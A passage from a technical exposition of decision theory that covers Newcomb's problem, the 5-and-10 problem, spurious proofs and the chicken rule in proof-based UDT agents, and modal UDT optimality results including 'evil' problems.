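| 80% opponent | defect | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate, using expected values |
| Cat | pet | don't pet | pet | pet, using expected values |
| Termite letter | refuse | pay | refuse | refuse, choosing a policy by expected value |

Functional decision theory also handles a problem on which both older theories do badly. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and will take it to town only if she predicts that it will pay her $1,000 on arrival. Causal and evidential agents would see nothing to gain by paying once in town, so the driver predicts that they won't pay and leaves them behind. A functional agent has a separate node for its response to each observation, and it sees that its response to arriving in town affects whether it gets there. It would therefore pay on arrival, so the driver takes it to town.

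All of this assumes that the agent already has the right graph, and Soares and Fallenstein raise two objections to that assumption. One is that nobody knows how to build such a graph from a description of the world. The builder would have to separate algorithms from the physical processes that run them, and recognize when two processes run the same algorithm, even if one version is written in an unfamiliar programming language or deliberately obscured. Graphs for ordinary causal decision theory have a milder form of this problem, because a real agent is a mass of transistors or neurons and it may be unclear which part of it is "the action".

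Their other objection is that nobody has defined how a change at one logical node should spread to the others. If the agent's algorithm outputs C, a program that copies the agent 80% of the time is clearly affected. It is much less clear how this should affect an algorithm that never mentions the agent but tends to give the same answers, or a player relying on an imperfect model of the agent.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept most of this. They say that working out these dependencies is perhaps the largest open question for their theory, and they aren't sure that Pearl's framework can answer it. The proof-based rule needs no graph, but it misses every dependence that PA can't prove. Arbital treats both approaches as incomplete versions of the same idea, that an agent should choose as if it were deciding the output of its own algorithm.

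### The case for taking both boxes

The argument for two-boxing is that the predictor has already filled box 2 or left it empty, so taking both boxes yields an extra $1,000 either way. A friend who could see inside box 2 would therefore advise taking both.

One-boxers respond by asking why two-boxers aren't rich. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents this dispute as a dialogue between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes two. Chloe objects that Erica is comparing people who had different opportunities. With a reliable predictor, most one-boxers find a full box and could have left with $1,001,000 by taking both, while most two-boxers find an empty one and could have left with at most $1,000. On her view, the two-boxer took all the money available and the one-boxer left $1,000 behind.

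The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a position, open to causal theorists, on which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the prediction, even though one-boxing itself is irrational. Arbital argues that this position is unstable. A causal agent would pay $10 before the prediction for a guard who will shoot it if it takes both boxes, then pay $10 after the prediction to send the guard away. Causal decision theory's advice would therefore depend on whether the prediction has been made. A causal theorist can reply that the agent's circumstances have changed, because it can affect what goes into the box only before the prediction.

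The dominance argument for two-boxing is that two boxes are better whether or not box 2 is full. Yudkowsky and Soares also deny that this argument is neutral between the theories, because it compares one-boxing and two-boxing while holding the prediction fixed. They would instead hold fixed the link between the prediction and the decision function, and by that standard two-boxing makes the agent worse off. This answers the claim that dominance settles the matter, but it doesn't show that their comparison is the right one, which is what the two sides disagree about.

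Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, makes the question about riches precise by asking which theory a policy-maker should promote in a whole population. Let x be the small prize and z the large one. Let Δ be the amount by which the probability of a two-boxing prediction would rise if everyone followed causal instead of evidential theory. Causal agents gain x by taking the extra box and lose zΔ through emptier boxes, so causal theory does better exactly when

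Δ < x/z.

With the usual prizes, x/z is 0.001, so evidential agents end up richer if the predictor responds even slightly to how people decide. If the predictor looks only at traits that a change of decision theory would not affect, Δ is zero and causal agents end up richer. A two-boxer can accept all of this and still say that these results concern which theory to teach people, not what to do when facing the boxes.

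Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, defends causal theory by asking how the predictor could work. A predictor accurate enough to make the two theories disagree could rely on statistical patterns alone in who takes one box, and Neal argues that it is then rational to take both. A nearly perfect predictor, however, would have to simulate the participant's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, as functionalists about the mind would say, participants can't tell whether they are the real person or the simulated one. A simulated person's choice causes the box to be full or empty, so causal theory recommends one box in this case. If there is an even chance of being the simulation, for example, and the simulated person wants the real one to get the money, taking one box gains an average of 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 499,500 over taking both.

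Neal still recommends defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and so still disagrees with the proof-based rule when the players run identical programs. But in Newcomb's problem, Neal and the rule recommend the same action in both of Neal's cases. If the predictor runs the agent's program, the proof-based agent takes one box. If the predictor uses only statistics about age or education, world() fills the box without calling agent(), so the chance p of a full box is the same for both actions. PA then proves that taking both boxes is worth 1,000 more, and the agent takes both.

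## Valid proofs that mislead the agent, and the rules that prevent it

The proof-based agent's good results depend on which implications its search finds. A spurious implication, which PA can prove only because it proves that the agent doesn't take the action, can lead the agent to choose badly. If the agent finds a proof that an action yields zero utility, it will avoid that action, even if the world program gives that action the highest utility. Checking the proof again doesn't help, because it contains no mistake.

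### The 5-and-10 problem

In the standard example, an agent that cares only about money chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. If agent() returns 5 or 10 according to the bill it takes, the world program needs only one line:

```
def world():
    return agent()
```

Suppose that, for each bill, the agent searches for a proof of the form "if I take this bill, the payoff is u" and keeps the first one it finds. It then takes the bill with the higher u. Suppose also that it searches in a simple order that can be formalized in PA. For the $5 bill, it looks for a proof of payoff 5 before any other payoff, and for the $10 bill, it looks for a proof of payoff 0 first.

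Benson-Tilsen shows how PA can then prove that the agent takes the $5 bill. The steps marked (∗) depend on the search order.

1. PA proves "if the agent takes $5, the payoff is 5", directly from the code of world().
2. PA proves that this statement is provable, by the first property of □.
3. (∗) PA proves that the agent finds this proof and records a payoff of 5 for the $5 bill.
4. Now suppose it is provable that the agent takes $5. Then it is also provable that the agent doesn't take $10.
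5. By the principle of explosion, "if the agent takes $10, the payoff is 0" is provable too.
6. (∗) The agent therefore finds a proof of this and records a payoff of 0 for the $10 bill.
7. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent takes $5.
8. Steps 4 to 7 give a proof in PA that if it is provable that the agent takes $5, then the agent takes $5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent takes $5. Since PA is sound, the agent does take it.

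Both marked steps go from "a proof exists" to "the agent finds this proof first". This matters most in step 6, because PA also has a genuine proof that the $10 bill pays 10. If PA couldn't prove which proof the agent would find first, the argument would fail at that step. Steps like these can't be available for every search order, because the same argument with the bills exchanged would then prove that the agent takes $10, and PA would be inconsistent.

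The reasoning is circular, but its conclusion is true. The agent avoids the $10 bill because it has proved that taking the bill pays 0, and PA can prove this because the agent avoids the bill.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives a version in which taking $10 is the default. The agent spends a fixed time looking for a single proof that taking $5 leads to x and taking $10 leads to y. If it finds one with x greater than y, it takes $5, and otherwise it takes $10. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes $5 it gets 5, and if it takes $10 it gets 0". If the agent finds a proof of P, it takes $5. The first half of P is then true because world() returns 5, and the second half is true because its premise is false. So PA can prove that if P is provable, P is true, and by Löb's theorem it proves P. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes $5, so extra thinking time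 makes this failure more likely.

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" by making the agent take $5 when it finds a proof. An agent that looked for short proofs first and took whichever bill came out better would take $10, because the genuine proofs are very short in such a simple world. But genuine proofs get longer as the world program gets more complicated, while spurious proofs hardly do, because they can skip over whatever the program does.

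A commenter on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* suggested using proof length to identify spurious implications. The test would call "if P then Q" silly when the shortest way to prove it is to refute P or to prove Q outright. Slepnev replied that he could defeat any such test by changing the proof system to make some proofs longer than others. Any guarantee that the agent behaves well would then depend on the order in which proofs appear, and nobody knew how to reason about that order in general.

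### A valid proof from an unreliable source

Slepnev had suggested that a realistic agent might accept proofs from elsewhere instead of searching for them itself. His *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) shows how this can go wrong. Benja Fallenstein was the first to point out that spurious proofs threaten updateless decision theory, and Slepnev wrote the example after others asked for a precise version.

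His agent receives a proof as input. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Otherwise, it decides by other means. Action 1 yields 5, and any other action yields 10.

The proof has to refer to the agent's response to that proof, and a proof can't be long enough to contain itself. So Slepnev adds a program, Q(), that produces the proof, and the world runs agent(Q()). Let X be the sentence "if agent(Q()) = 1, the payoff is 5, and if agent(Q()) ≠ 1, the payoff is at most 5". Q() searches through all possible proofs until it finds a proof of X, then returns it.

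If X is provable, Q() finds a proof, and the agent accepts it, takes action 1 and gets 5. This makes both halves of X true. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves that if X is provable, X is true. By Löb's theorem, X is provable, so Q() finds a proof and the agent gets 5 instead of 10.

So an agent can't safely act on a valid proof unless it knows something about how its source chooses which proofs to supply. A source can also mislead the agent by accident. Suppose the world program does a long calculation before it pays out 10. The genuine proof that the other action is better has to account for this calculation, but the spurious proof in favour of action 1 doesn't. A search that starts with the actions likely to have the shortest proofs could then find the spurious proof first. Slepnev adds that if the long calculation ended in a payoff of 0 instead of 10, the agent might take the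 right action because of a spurious proof.

### The chicken rule

The agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* avoids these traps by immediately taking any action that PA proves it won't take. The post calls this chicken rule "playing chicken with the universe". Nesov had worked out the rule in April 2011, before oracles came into the discussion, as an instruction to immediately perform any action that implies an absurdity.

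If PA is sound, the agent never acts on this rule. Acting on it would mean taking an action that PA had proved the agent wouldn't take, and a sound system proves no falsehoods. The rule works by changing what PA can prove about the agent.

Slepnev uses two lemmas to show that this agent one-boxes in Newcomb's problem. As before, action 1 is one-boxing and action 2 is two-boxing.

**Lemma 1.** PA proves that agent() = 1 implies world() = 1,000,000, and that agent() = 2 implies world() = 1,000.

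As in the version with a length limit, both implications follow from the code of world() alone.

**Lemma 2.** PA proves no other payoff for either action.

Suppose that PA also proved that agent() = 1 implies world() = 42. Together with Lemma 1, this would show that if agent() = 1, then 42 = 1,000,000. PA would therefore prove that agent() ≠ 1. By the chicken rule, the agent would then take an action that PA proves it does not take, which contradicts the soundness of PA. The argument for action 2 is the same.

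By the two lemmas, the agent can only find payoffs of 1,000,000 for one-boxing and 1,000 for two-boxing, whatever order it searches in, so it one-boxes.

The same reasoning applies to the two bills. If PA proved that the agent takes $5, it would also prove that the agent doesn't take $10. The chicken rule would then make the agent take $10, so the implication that Löb's theorem requires, that the agent takes $5 if PA proves it does, no longer follows.

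The post originally said that a violation of Lemma 2 would make PA inconsistent, but Slepnev changed "inconsistent" to "unsound" after a commenter objected. Later comments worked out when the distinction matters. Suppose the agent checks action 1 first. If PA refutes action 1, PA can also prove that the refutation exists and that the agent therefore takes action 1, so PA is inconsistent. If PA refutes only action 2, it can't prove that the agent takes action 2 without proving that there is no refutation of action 1. PA can't prove that, so it might be consistent but unsound.

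With one-boxing checked first, the agent's rule comes down to a familiar equation. Let A say that the agent one-boxes. It one-boxes if PA proves ¬A, two-boxes if PA proves A but not ¬A, and otherwise one-boxes because that pays more:

A ↔ □¬A ∨ ¬□A.

This is also the equation for Slepnev's agent made of sentences, which has no chicken rule.

### Trying the best outcome first

The two agents have the same equation because the agent made of sentences first tests for the impossible outcome of getting both amounts. Either test can succeed only if PA proves that the agent doesn't take the action, and the agent would then take it, as the chicken rule requires.

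Testing outcomes from best to worst gives a similar protection in general. If PA proves that the agent doesn't take some action, then PA also proves that this action leads to the best outcome on the list. At least one test for the best outcome therefore succeeds, and the agent takes the first action that passes. Since PA is sound and the agent takes that action, it gets the best outcome.

So either the agent gets the best outcome, or PA refutes none of its actions and there are no spurious implications to find. Some spurious implications can be provable, but they do no harm. Fallenstein pointed this out in a comment on *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, correcting Slepnev's claim that the design made them all unprovable.

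In Fallenstein's example, an agent chooses between $5 and $10. If it tests the $10 bill first, it immediately finds a proof that taking $10 leads to the best outcome, and takes it. PA can prove all this, so it also proves that the agent doesn't take $5, and therefore that taking $5 would lead to a payoff of $10. This implication is spurious, but it does no harm because the agent has already taken the $10.

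If the agent tests the $5 bill first, it asks whether PA proves that taking $5 leads to 10. PA could prove this only by proving that the agent doesn't take $5, and the agent would then take the $5. So if F is the statement that the agent takes $5, then F ↔ □¬F. The solution is F = □⊥, as in the reversed chocolate offer. The agent takes $10, but PA can't prove this.

The protection applies only when the agent evaluates its own actions. Soares and Fallenstein show this by applying the same search to a different program, which always returns Low. The actions High, Med and Low have payoffs of 3, 2 and 1. PA easily proves that this program doesn't return Med, and therefore that if it returns Med, the payoff is 3. If the search considers Med before High, it selects Med as the best action available to the program, although High has a higher payoff. The program returns Low whatever the search finds,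 so its behaviour can't rule out the spurious proof.

### Protection without an oracle

The agents above use an oracle or provability logic, but a program that searches through actual proofs needs a version of the chicken rule that it can finish checking. *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Nesov, 2012) treats the rule as a way for an agent to make itself unpredictable to a given method of prediction. The agent looks for the prediction and does something else. Turing's proof that no program can solve the halting problem uses the same trick.

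When the rule has a length limit, the agent takes an action if it finds a proof, no longer than N, that it won't take that action. A large enough N prevents the agent from finding misleading proofs before it decides, but choosing N requires knowing how long the genuine proofs are. A commenter noted that N is part of the agent's code, so raising it could make proofs about the agent longer. Nesov agreed this was possible. His method needs an upper bound on the length of the genuine proofs that still holds after N increases.

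Slepnev's 2012 model without proof limits chooses the length during the search:

1. Search for proofs of the form "agent() = a implies world() = u" until there is at least one for each action.
2. Let L be the length of the longest of these proofs. Check all proofs shorter than 10ᴸ for one that agent() ≠ a, for any action a. If there is one, return that a.
3. Otherwise, return the action with the highest payoff found in step 1.

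Suppose this agent faces the two bills and step 1 finds a spurious proof that taking $10 pays 0. A proof is at least as long as the statement it proves, and this statement mentions the world program, so L is probably larger than the program's source code. In such a simple world, a genuine proof that taking $10 pays 10 fits well within 10ᴸ. Combining the two proofs gives a short proof that the agent doesn't take $10. Step 2 finds it, and the agent takes $10. PA has then proved a falsehood, so if PA is sound, step 1 never finds the spurious proof.

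Nesov described this as taking the first argument that turns up and then defending it against close competitors. A commenter asked why the agent should search up to 10ᴸ instead of L + 1. With L + 1, the agent might ignore a rival proof just because it was ten symbols longer, which would be a poor reason. Slepnev thought L + 1 would probably work in practice, but a fast-growing limit makes it easier to prove things about the agent.

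The model still fails if the genuine proofs are exponentially longer than the spurious ones. A function that grows faster than 10ᴸ would allow a larger gap, but any particular function has some limit. The guarantee also depends on the world program's source code, and may not carry over to a different program that always returns the same payoff as the original. Slepnev accepts this because he doesn't want all programs with the same output to count as the same decision problem.

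### Which payoff the agent tests first

Benson-Tilsen worked out exactly when an agent with an oracle but no chicken rule goes wrong. For each action, his agent goes down a list of possible payoffs, asking the oracle whether PA proves that the action leads to that payoff, and records the first for which the answer is yes. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff, breaking ties in favor of the highest-numbered action.

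He assumes that the true payoff depends only on the action, and that PA can prove what each action's payoff is. Under these assumptions, he proves that the agent's choice depends only on the true payoffs and the first payoff on each list.

Suppose the agent records a payoff other than an action's true one. PA then proves two different payoffs for the action, so it proves that the agent doesn't take the action, and from that it proves every payoff for it. The agent must therefore have stopped at the first payoff on its list. So for every action, the agent records either the true payoff or the first one it tested.

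In the choice between the two bills, suppose the agent tests 5 first for the $5 bill and 0 first for the $10 bill. It always records 5 for the $5 bill. For the $10 bill it records 0 if PA proves that it doesn't take $10, and 10 otherwise. So it takes $5 exactly when PA proves that it takes $5:

F ↔ □F.

This is the sentence that asserts its own provability, which is true by Löb's theorem. The agent takes $5.

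Now suppose the agent tests 100 first for both bills. If PA proved that the agent wouldn't take one of the bills, the agent would record 100 for that bill. Since 100 is higher than either true payoff, the agent would then take a bill that PA had proved it wouldn't take. PA is sound, so this can't happen. The agent therefore records the true payoffs, 5 and 10, and takes the $10 bill.

With two actions, the general rule is that the agent takes the worse action exactly when two numbers both exceed the first payoff tested for the better action. The two numbers are the worse action's true payoff and the first payoff tested for it. Leaving ties aside, this gives:

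| First payoff tested for $5 | First payoff tested for $10 | Bill the agent takes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0 | $5 |
| 100 | 0 | $5 |
| 0 | 3 | $10 |
| 0 | 7 | $10 |
| 100 | 100 | $10 |

Löb's theorem explains the rule. Suppose PA can prove that the agent doesn't take the better action. The agent then records the first-tested payoff for that action. For the worse action, it records either the true payoff or the first-tested one, and both are higher than the payoff it recorded for the better action. So it doesn't take the better action. PA can prove this whole implication, so by Löb's theorem it also proves, without the supposition, that the agent doesn't take the better action.

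With more actions, we can say that one action dominates another if its true payoff and its first-tested payoff are both higher than the other's first-tested payoff. The agent takes the only action that dominates every better action and isn't dominated by any worse action.

An agent that doesn't yet know which action is better can protect itself by first testing, for every action, a payoff higher than any it could get. PA can prove that an action yields such a payoff only if it refutes the action, so this amounts to the chicken rule. Benson-Tilsen concludes that this is the only search order that always finds the best action, apart from starting with the highest possible payoff if there is one. He considers the action with the lowest first-tested payoff and supposes that this payoff is below some possible payoff y. If another action pays y, it dominates the first one, and the agent ignores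 the first action however much it pays.

The last step needs payoffs above y. With only a few possible payoffs, ties can allow other search orders to work. Suppose there are two actions and the only possible payoffs are 0, 5 and 10. If the agent tests 10 first for action 1 and 5 first for action 2, it always takes the better action, because it breaks ties in favour of action 2. The claim that only one search order works therefore needs payoffs with no upper limit.

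### Why other designs end up playing chicken

Benson-Tilsen later replaced this result with a more general one that doesn't assume the agent goes through a list of payoffs. The agent can be any program that chooses from finitely many actions and learns about the world only by asking an oracle whether PA proves that an action leads to a payoff. The result has four assumptions:

- There are infinitely many possible payoffs.
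- For each action, PA proves at least one payoff.
- The agent reaches a decision whatever pattern of answers it might get from the oracle.
- The agent gets the best available payoff in every simple world, meaning one that just looks up the payoff for the agent's action in a table.

Any such agent must follow the chicken rule. It has to check its actions one by one, take any action that PA proves it won't take, and otherwise take the one with the highest provable payoff. Only the order of the checks can vary, and it can depend on the payoffs the agent has already learned.

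Going rank by rank quickly shows why. At rank 0, every statement counts as provable, so the oracle answers yes to every question and the agent takes some action. From rank 1 on, PA no longer proves that the agent avoids that action, so the agent learns the action's true payoff, while the oracle still answers yes to every question about the other actions. If the agent then takes a new action, it learns that action's payoff at the next rank, and so on. Once it repeats an action, it learns nothing new and its choice stays the same.

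If the agent repeats an action before it has tried them all, it chooses without learning the payoff of some untried action. If the table is changed so that this action has a higher payoff than all the others, the agent gets the same answers as before and makes the same choice, so it misses the best payoff. To do well in every simple world, the agent must therefore play chicken, which means taking each action at some rank while PA still refutes it.

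The assumption that PA proves a payoff for every action excludes many worlds with several agents. If another agent also uses an oracle, PA can't disprove that the oracle answers yes to everything, so it often can't prove what the other agent will do. Benson-Tilsen says he doesn't know whether an agent without the chicken rule could do equally well if it failed to reach a decision only on patterns of answers that never occur.

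### Objections to the chicken rule

Benson-Tilsen finds the rule "not a wholly satisfactory solution", because the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge. The agent can't prove in PA what it will do, but it can still prove what each action leads to. A stronger system, such as the standard axioms of set theory, can prove that PA is sound and therefore prove what the agent will choose. Slepnev counts PA's inability to prove the agent's action as an advantage, because it lets each action keep its own consequences even though the world is deterministic.

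Nesov at first thought that the chicken rule solved a long-standing problem about counterfactuals, and then became less impressed. He noted that replacing the agent with an equivalent program that PA can't analyse would have the same effect. But that requires finding every copy of the agent in the world, and anyone who could do so would already have solved the problem. The chicken rule may avoid this difficulty because the agent makes itself opaque to PA, wherever its copies are.

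Benson-Tilsen's results suggest that agents need this opacity to do well in every simple world, at least if they can find every proof. He calls his first result only "some small evidence" for this. An agent may not need the opacity in a particular world. For example, Fallenstein's agent that tests the $10 bill first can prove what it will do and still takes $10.

*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* describes a case in which the evidence about the agent's choice is physical. The agent pictures a number just before selecting it and at no other time, so a brain scan can show that it will select 5. If the agent saw the scan and added "I select 5" to its axioms, it could prove that it doesn't select 10, and the chicken rule would then make it select 10. So the rule protects the agent from this information only by making such a prediction false whenever the agent accepts it as an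 axiom.

An agent that can edit its own code might delete the rule, which seems harmless to remove because the agent never acts on it if PA is sound. But removing it may make new statements about the agent provable in PA, and the agent may then take the $5 bill. Benson-Tilsen leaves open whether the agent would recognize this and keep the rule. An agent that tries outcomes from best to worst has no separate rule to delete, although it could still change the order of its tests.

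The chicken rule is also hard to extend to agents that reason with probabilities. Like the evidential agent, such an agent can't evaluate an action it is certain it won't take. The natural counterpart of the rule is to immediately take any action that has probability zero. But Benson-Tilsen warns that in Paul Christiano's framework for assigning probabilities to logical sentences, this may give the action only an infinitesimal probability, smaller than every positive real number.

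Another approach is to take every action occasionally at random, which Demski and Garrabrant call epsilon-exploration. The agent must be unable to predict when it will explore. They suggest having the agent switch to another action whenever it becomes too confident about what it will do, which is close to playing chicken. A comment on *Stabilizing logical counterfactuals by pseudorandomization* says that playing chicken corresponds to a very low "temperature" in an agent that chooses at random, where the temperature controls how random the choice is.

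Random choices give every action a positive probability, but the resulting estimates can still mislead. A commenter on the oracle model proposed analysing Newcomb's problem as though each copy of the agent had a small chance of being replaced by a random program. Slepnev objected that the copies would have to be replaced together. If they are replaced independently and the agent normally two-boxes, then one-boxing most likely means that a random program replaced only the copy making the actual choice. In that case the predictor's copy still two-boxed, so box 2 is empty. One-boxing therefore seems to pay almost nothing, and the agent keeps two-boxing.

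Demski and Garrabrant give an example of the same difficulty outside Newcomb's problem. Someone applies to be a security guard, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character. Stealing might be worthwhile if it were a rare random act that the interviewer couldn't predict or chose to excuse as a one-off. But an applicant who stole as a policy wouldn't get the job. So an agent that learned about stealing only from its random experiments would draw the wrong conclusion about stealing deliberately.

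## Which problems the rule is guaranteed to solve, and where it fails

Benson-Tilsen's uniqueness result is about simple worlds, in which PA can prove each action's payoff. In some other worlds, the payoff still depends only on the action, but PA can't prove what it is. Fallenstein proved in November 2014 that modal UDT, which searches for proofs about the best outcome first, can do as well as any agent in these worlds too, provided it has strong enough axioms. The guarantee doesn't cover worlds where the payoff depends on what can be proved about the agent.

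### Problems that depend only on the action

A decision problem is extensional if any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome, however they chose it. It is provably extensional if the provability logic GL proves this. Let a and b be any two lists of action sentences, and let P(a) be the outcome formulas with the sentences in a filled in. GL must then prove

(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b)),

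where ↔ between two lists means that their members match one by one.

If the action letters occur only outside □, this condition holds by ordinary logic. Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor is an example.

A letter inside □ can break the condition. Suppose an agent wins a prize if and only if PA proves that it says yes, so o = □a. One agent says yes unconditionally, so its action sentence is ⊤. Another says yes if and only if PA is consistent, so its action sentence is ¬□⊥. Both say yes, but PA proves ⊤ and doesn't prove ¬□⊥, so only the unconditional agent wins.

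### The optimality theorem

In an extensional problem, each action i leads to a single outcome f(i). Some trivial agent gets the best of these outcomes by taking the right action without any reasoning. Fallenstein's theorem is that for every provably extensional problem, there is a true sentence φ such that modal UDT also gets the best outcome if it searches for proofs in PA with φ as an extra axiom.

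PA with φ as an extra axiom proves X exactly when PA alone proves φ → X, so we can write each of the agent's tests in the existing notation as □(φ → (Aᵢ → Uⱼ)).

The proof takes φ to be the whole table, "action 1 leads to f(1), action 2 leads to f(2), and so on". Let j be the best outcome in the table, and let i be the first action that leads to it.

1. The problem is provably extensional, so PA with φ proves that if the agent takes action i, it gets outcome j. The search therefore stops at this test, if not before.
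2. Suppose the search stops earlier, at a proof that some action leads to some outcome. The agent then takes that action. PA is sound and φ is true, so the proven implication is true, and the agent gets that outcome.
3. The search runs from best to worst, so that outcome is at least as good as j. No agent can do better than j, so the outcome is j itself.

φ gives the agent the answer, which may look like cheating. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves a version with weaker assumptions, which Paul Christiano suggested. On a provably extensional problem, modal UDT does at least as well as any other modal decision theory if modal UDT's axioms prove which action the other theory takes and what it gets.

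Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff then found that the extra axioms don't have to mention the problem. For a large enough n, adding ¬□ⁿ⊥ to PA is enough. The result is PA+n, where PA+1 is PA with the axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 is PA+1 with the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on.

The rank tables show why this works. The sentence □ⁿ⊥ is true only at ranks below n, so adding its negation rules out those ranks. PA+n therefore proves a sentence without letters exactly when the sentence is true at every rank from n on. Since the values of a formula with n boxes stay the same from rank n on, PA+n can prove the whole table for any extensional problem whose outcome formulas have at most n boxes each. Larger values of n work too. According to the same post, Fallenstein checked that the result also holds for a version of modal UDT with an explicit chicken rule.

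### A prize that depends on PA's consistency

Suppose action 1 wins a prize if PA is consistent, and action 2 wins it if PA is inconsistent. The formula for winning is

(a₁ ∧ ¬□⊥) ∨ (a₂ ∧ □⊥).

The action letters are outside □, so the problem is provably extensional. PA is consistent, so action 1 is the right choice.

One might expect an agent that uses PA to prove nothing here and fall back on its default, action 1, which would win by luck. It actually does worse than that:

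| Rank | Is PA consistent? | First test to succeed | Action | Prize |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | no | action 1 wins | 1 | no |
| 1 | yes | action 2 wins | 2 | no |
| 2 | yes | action 1 loses | 1 | yes |
| 3 and above | yes | action 2 loses | 2 | no |

If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so the agent's first test would succeed and the agent would take action 1. PA can prove this, so it can also prove that if the agent takes action 2, PA is consistent and action 2 loses. None of the other three implications is provable, so losing is the best outcome the agent can prove an action leads to, and it takes action 2.

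If we swap the prizes, so that action 2 wins when PA is consistent, the same reasoning proves that action 2 wins, and the agent takes it. So with PA alone, the agent's success here depends on how we number its actions.

An agent that uses PA+1 has PA's consistency as an axiom. In the original problem, it immediately proves that action 1 wins, and takes it.

### Evil problems

No single modal decision theory is best on every extensional problem. Fallenstein showed this by formalizing an argument from LessWrong. For any theory T with at least two actions and two outcomes, there is an "evil" problem that compares the agent's action with the action T takes on the same problem. The agent gets the best outcome if the two actions differ and the second best if they match.

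The definition is circular because the problem refers to what T does on it, but the fixed-point theorem provides sentences that describe T's action. These sentences contain no letters, and the letters for the real agent's actions appear only outside □, so the problem is provably extensional. T always takes the same action as itself and so gets the second-best outcome, while a trivial agent that always takes a different action from T gets the best.

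When modal UDT with PA and two actions faces its own evil problem, the best outcome is impossible. "Action 1 leads to the best outcome" is therefore equivalent to ¬A₁, and "action 2 leads to the best outcome" is equivalent to A₁. "Action 1 leads to the second-best outcome" is provable. These are the same tests as in Newcomb's problem, so A₁ has the same solution, □□⊥ → □⊥. The agent takes action 1, but an agent that always takes action 2 does better.

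This doesn't contradict the optimality theorem, which guarantees a strong enough system for each problem but allows that system to differ between problems. PA+2 has ¬□□⊥ as an axiom, so it proves □□⊥ → □⊥. Modal UDT with PA+2 can therefore prove that the PA-based agent takes action 1 and that action 2 leads to the best outcome, so it takes action 2. But this version has an evil problem of its own, which modal UDT with PA+4 can solve. In general, every version with PA+n has an evil problem that PA+(n+2) is enough to solve.

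Losing to the trivial agent may not show a fault in the theory. The problem requires an answer that is slightly too hard for modal UDT to find, and the trivial agent has that answer built in. Under Christiano's standard, modal UDT has to match a rival only when its own axioms prove what the rival does.

The theorem also compares an agent's results with those of other agents. *Third-person counterfactuals* distinguishes this from asking whether the same agent would have done better by acting differently. An agent facing its own evil problem would still match itself if it chose differently, so it loses nothing by the second test.

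### A predictor that relies on proof

The problems so far have depended on what the agent does, but a problem can also depend on what PA can prove about the agent. The agent wins a "yes" offer if and only if PA proves that it says yes, and a "no" offer if and only if PA proves that it says no. An agent that always says yes wins the first, and one that always says no wins the second, but no modal decision theory wins both.

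The reason is that a modal decision theory gives the same answer to both offers at rank 0. Actions and outcomes appear in the theory only inside □, and every □ statement is true at rank 0. Suppose the answer there is yes. Then under the "no" offer, "the agent says no" is false at rank 0, so PA can't prove it, and the agent doesn't win, whatever it finally says. If the answer at rank 0 is no, the agent fails to win the "yes" offer for the same reason.

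Newcomb's problem changes in a similar way if the predictor has to prove its prediction. Let A say that the agent one-boxes, and let the predictor fill box 2 if and only if PA proves A:

P ↔ □A.

There are now four possible payoffs. A one-boxer gets 1,000,000 or 0, and a two-boxer gets 1,001,000 or 1,000. If modal UDT tests one-boxing first for each payoff, its eight tests and the implications they ask PA to prove are:

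| Payoff | For one-boxing | For two-boxing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,001,000 | ¬A | A ∨ □A |
| 1,000,000 | ¬A ∨ □A | A |
| 1,000 | ¬A | A ∨ ¬□A |
| 0 | ¬A ∨ ¬□A | A |

Going through the ranks gives:

| Rank | First test to succeed | Agent | Box 2 | Payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | one-boxing gets 1,001,000 | one-boxes | full | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | two-boxing gets 1,001,000 | two-boxes | full | 1,001,000 |
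| 2 | two-boxing gets 1,001,000 | two-boxes | empty | 1,000 |
| 3 | one-boxing gets 1,000,000 | one-boxes | empty | 0 |
| 4 and above | none | takes its default | empty | 0 or 1,000 |

From rank 4 on, every test fails because each of the eight implications is false at some lower rank, so the agent takes its default action. Box 2 is empty whichever action that is, because A is false at ranks 1 and 2 and PA therefore doesn't prove it. The agent gets nothing if the default is one-boxing, as it is when modal UDT counts one-boxing as action 1, and 1,000 if the default is two-boxing.

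If the agent tests two-boxing first, the only implication PA proves is that one-boxing gets 0, so the agent one-boxes and gets 0.

An agent that one-boxes without thinking gets the million, since PA can easily prove what it does. Modal UDT would need to prove that if it one-boxes, the box is full, which means proving A → □A. With the perfect predictor, the problem's definition linked the choice to the box. Here the link holds only if PA can prove that the agent one-boxes.

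Stronger axioms don't solve this. If the agent uses PA+n, it goes through the same sequence of choices n ranks later and ends up at its default. If the predictor uses PA+n instead, the agent still two-boxes at rank n for every n above 0. PA+n therefore doesn't prove that the agent one-boxes, and the box stays empty.

*PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* shows that PA+100 can fail to predict an "escalating" version of the agent, even one that runs far fewer than 100 tests. This version uses a stronger system for each new test, so that later searches can use the fact that earlier ones failed. Suppose action 2 pays 5, while action 1 pays 10 if PA+100 proves that the agent takes action 2, and 0 otherwise. The agent takes action 2. But if PA+100 were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so action 1 would pay 10 and the agent would take action 1. PA+100 can't prove its own consistency,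 so it can't prove that the agent takes action 2.

The post also shows that the escalating agent can do badly when the prediction is correct. If we swap the 10 and the 0, PA+100 does prove that the agent takes action 2, and the agent gets 5, whereas an agent that always takes action 1 gets 10.

### An agent that out-reasons its predictor

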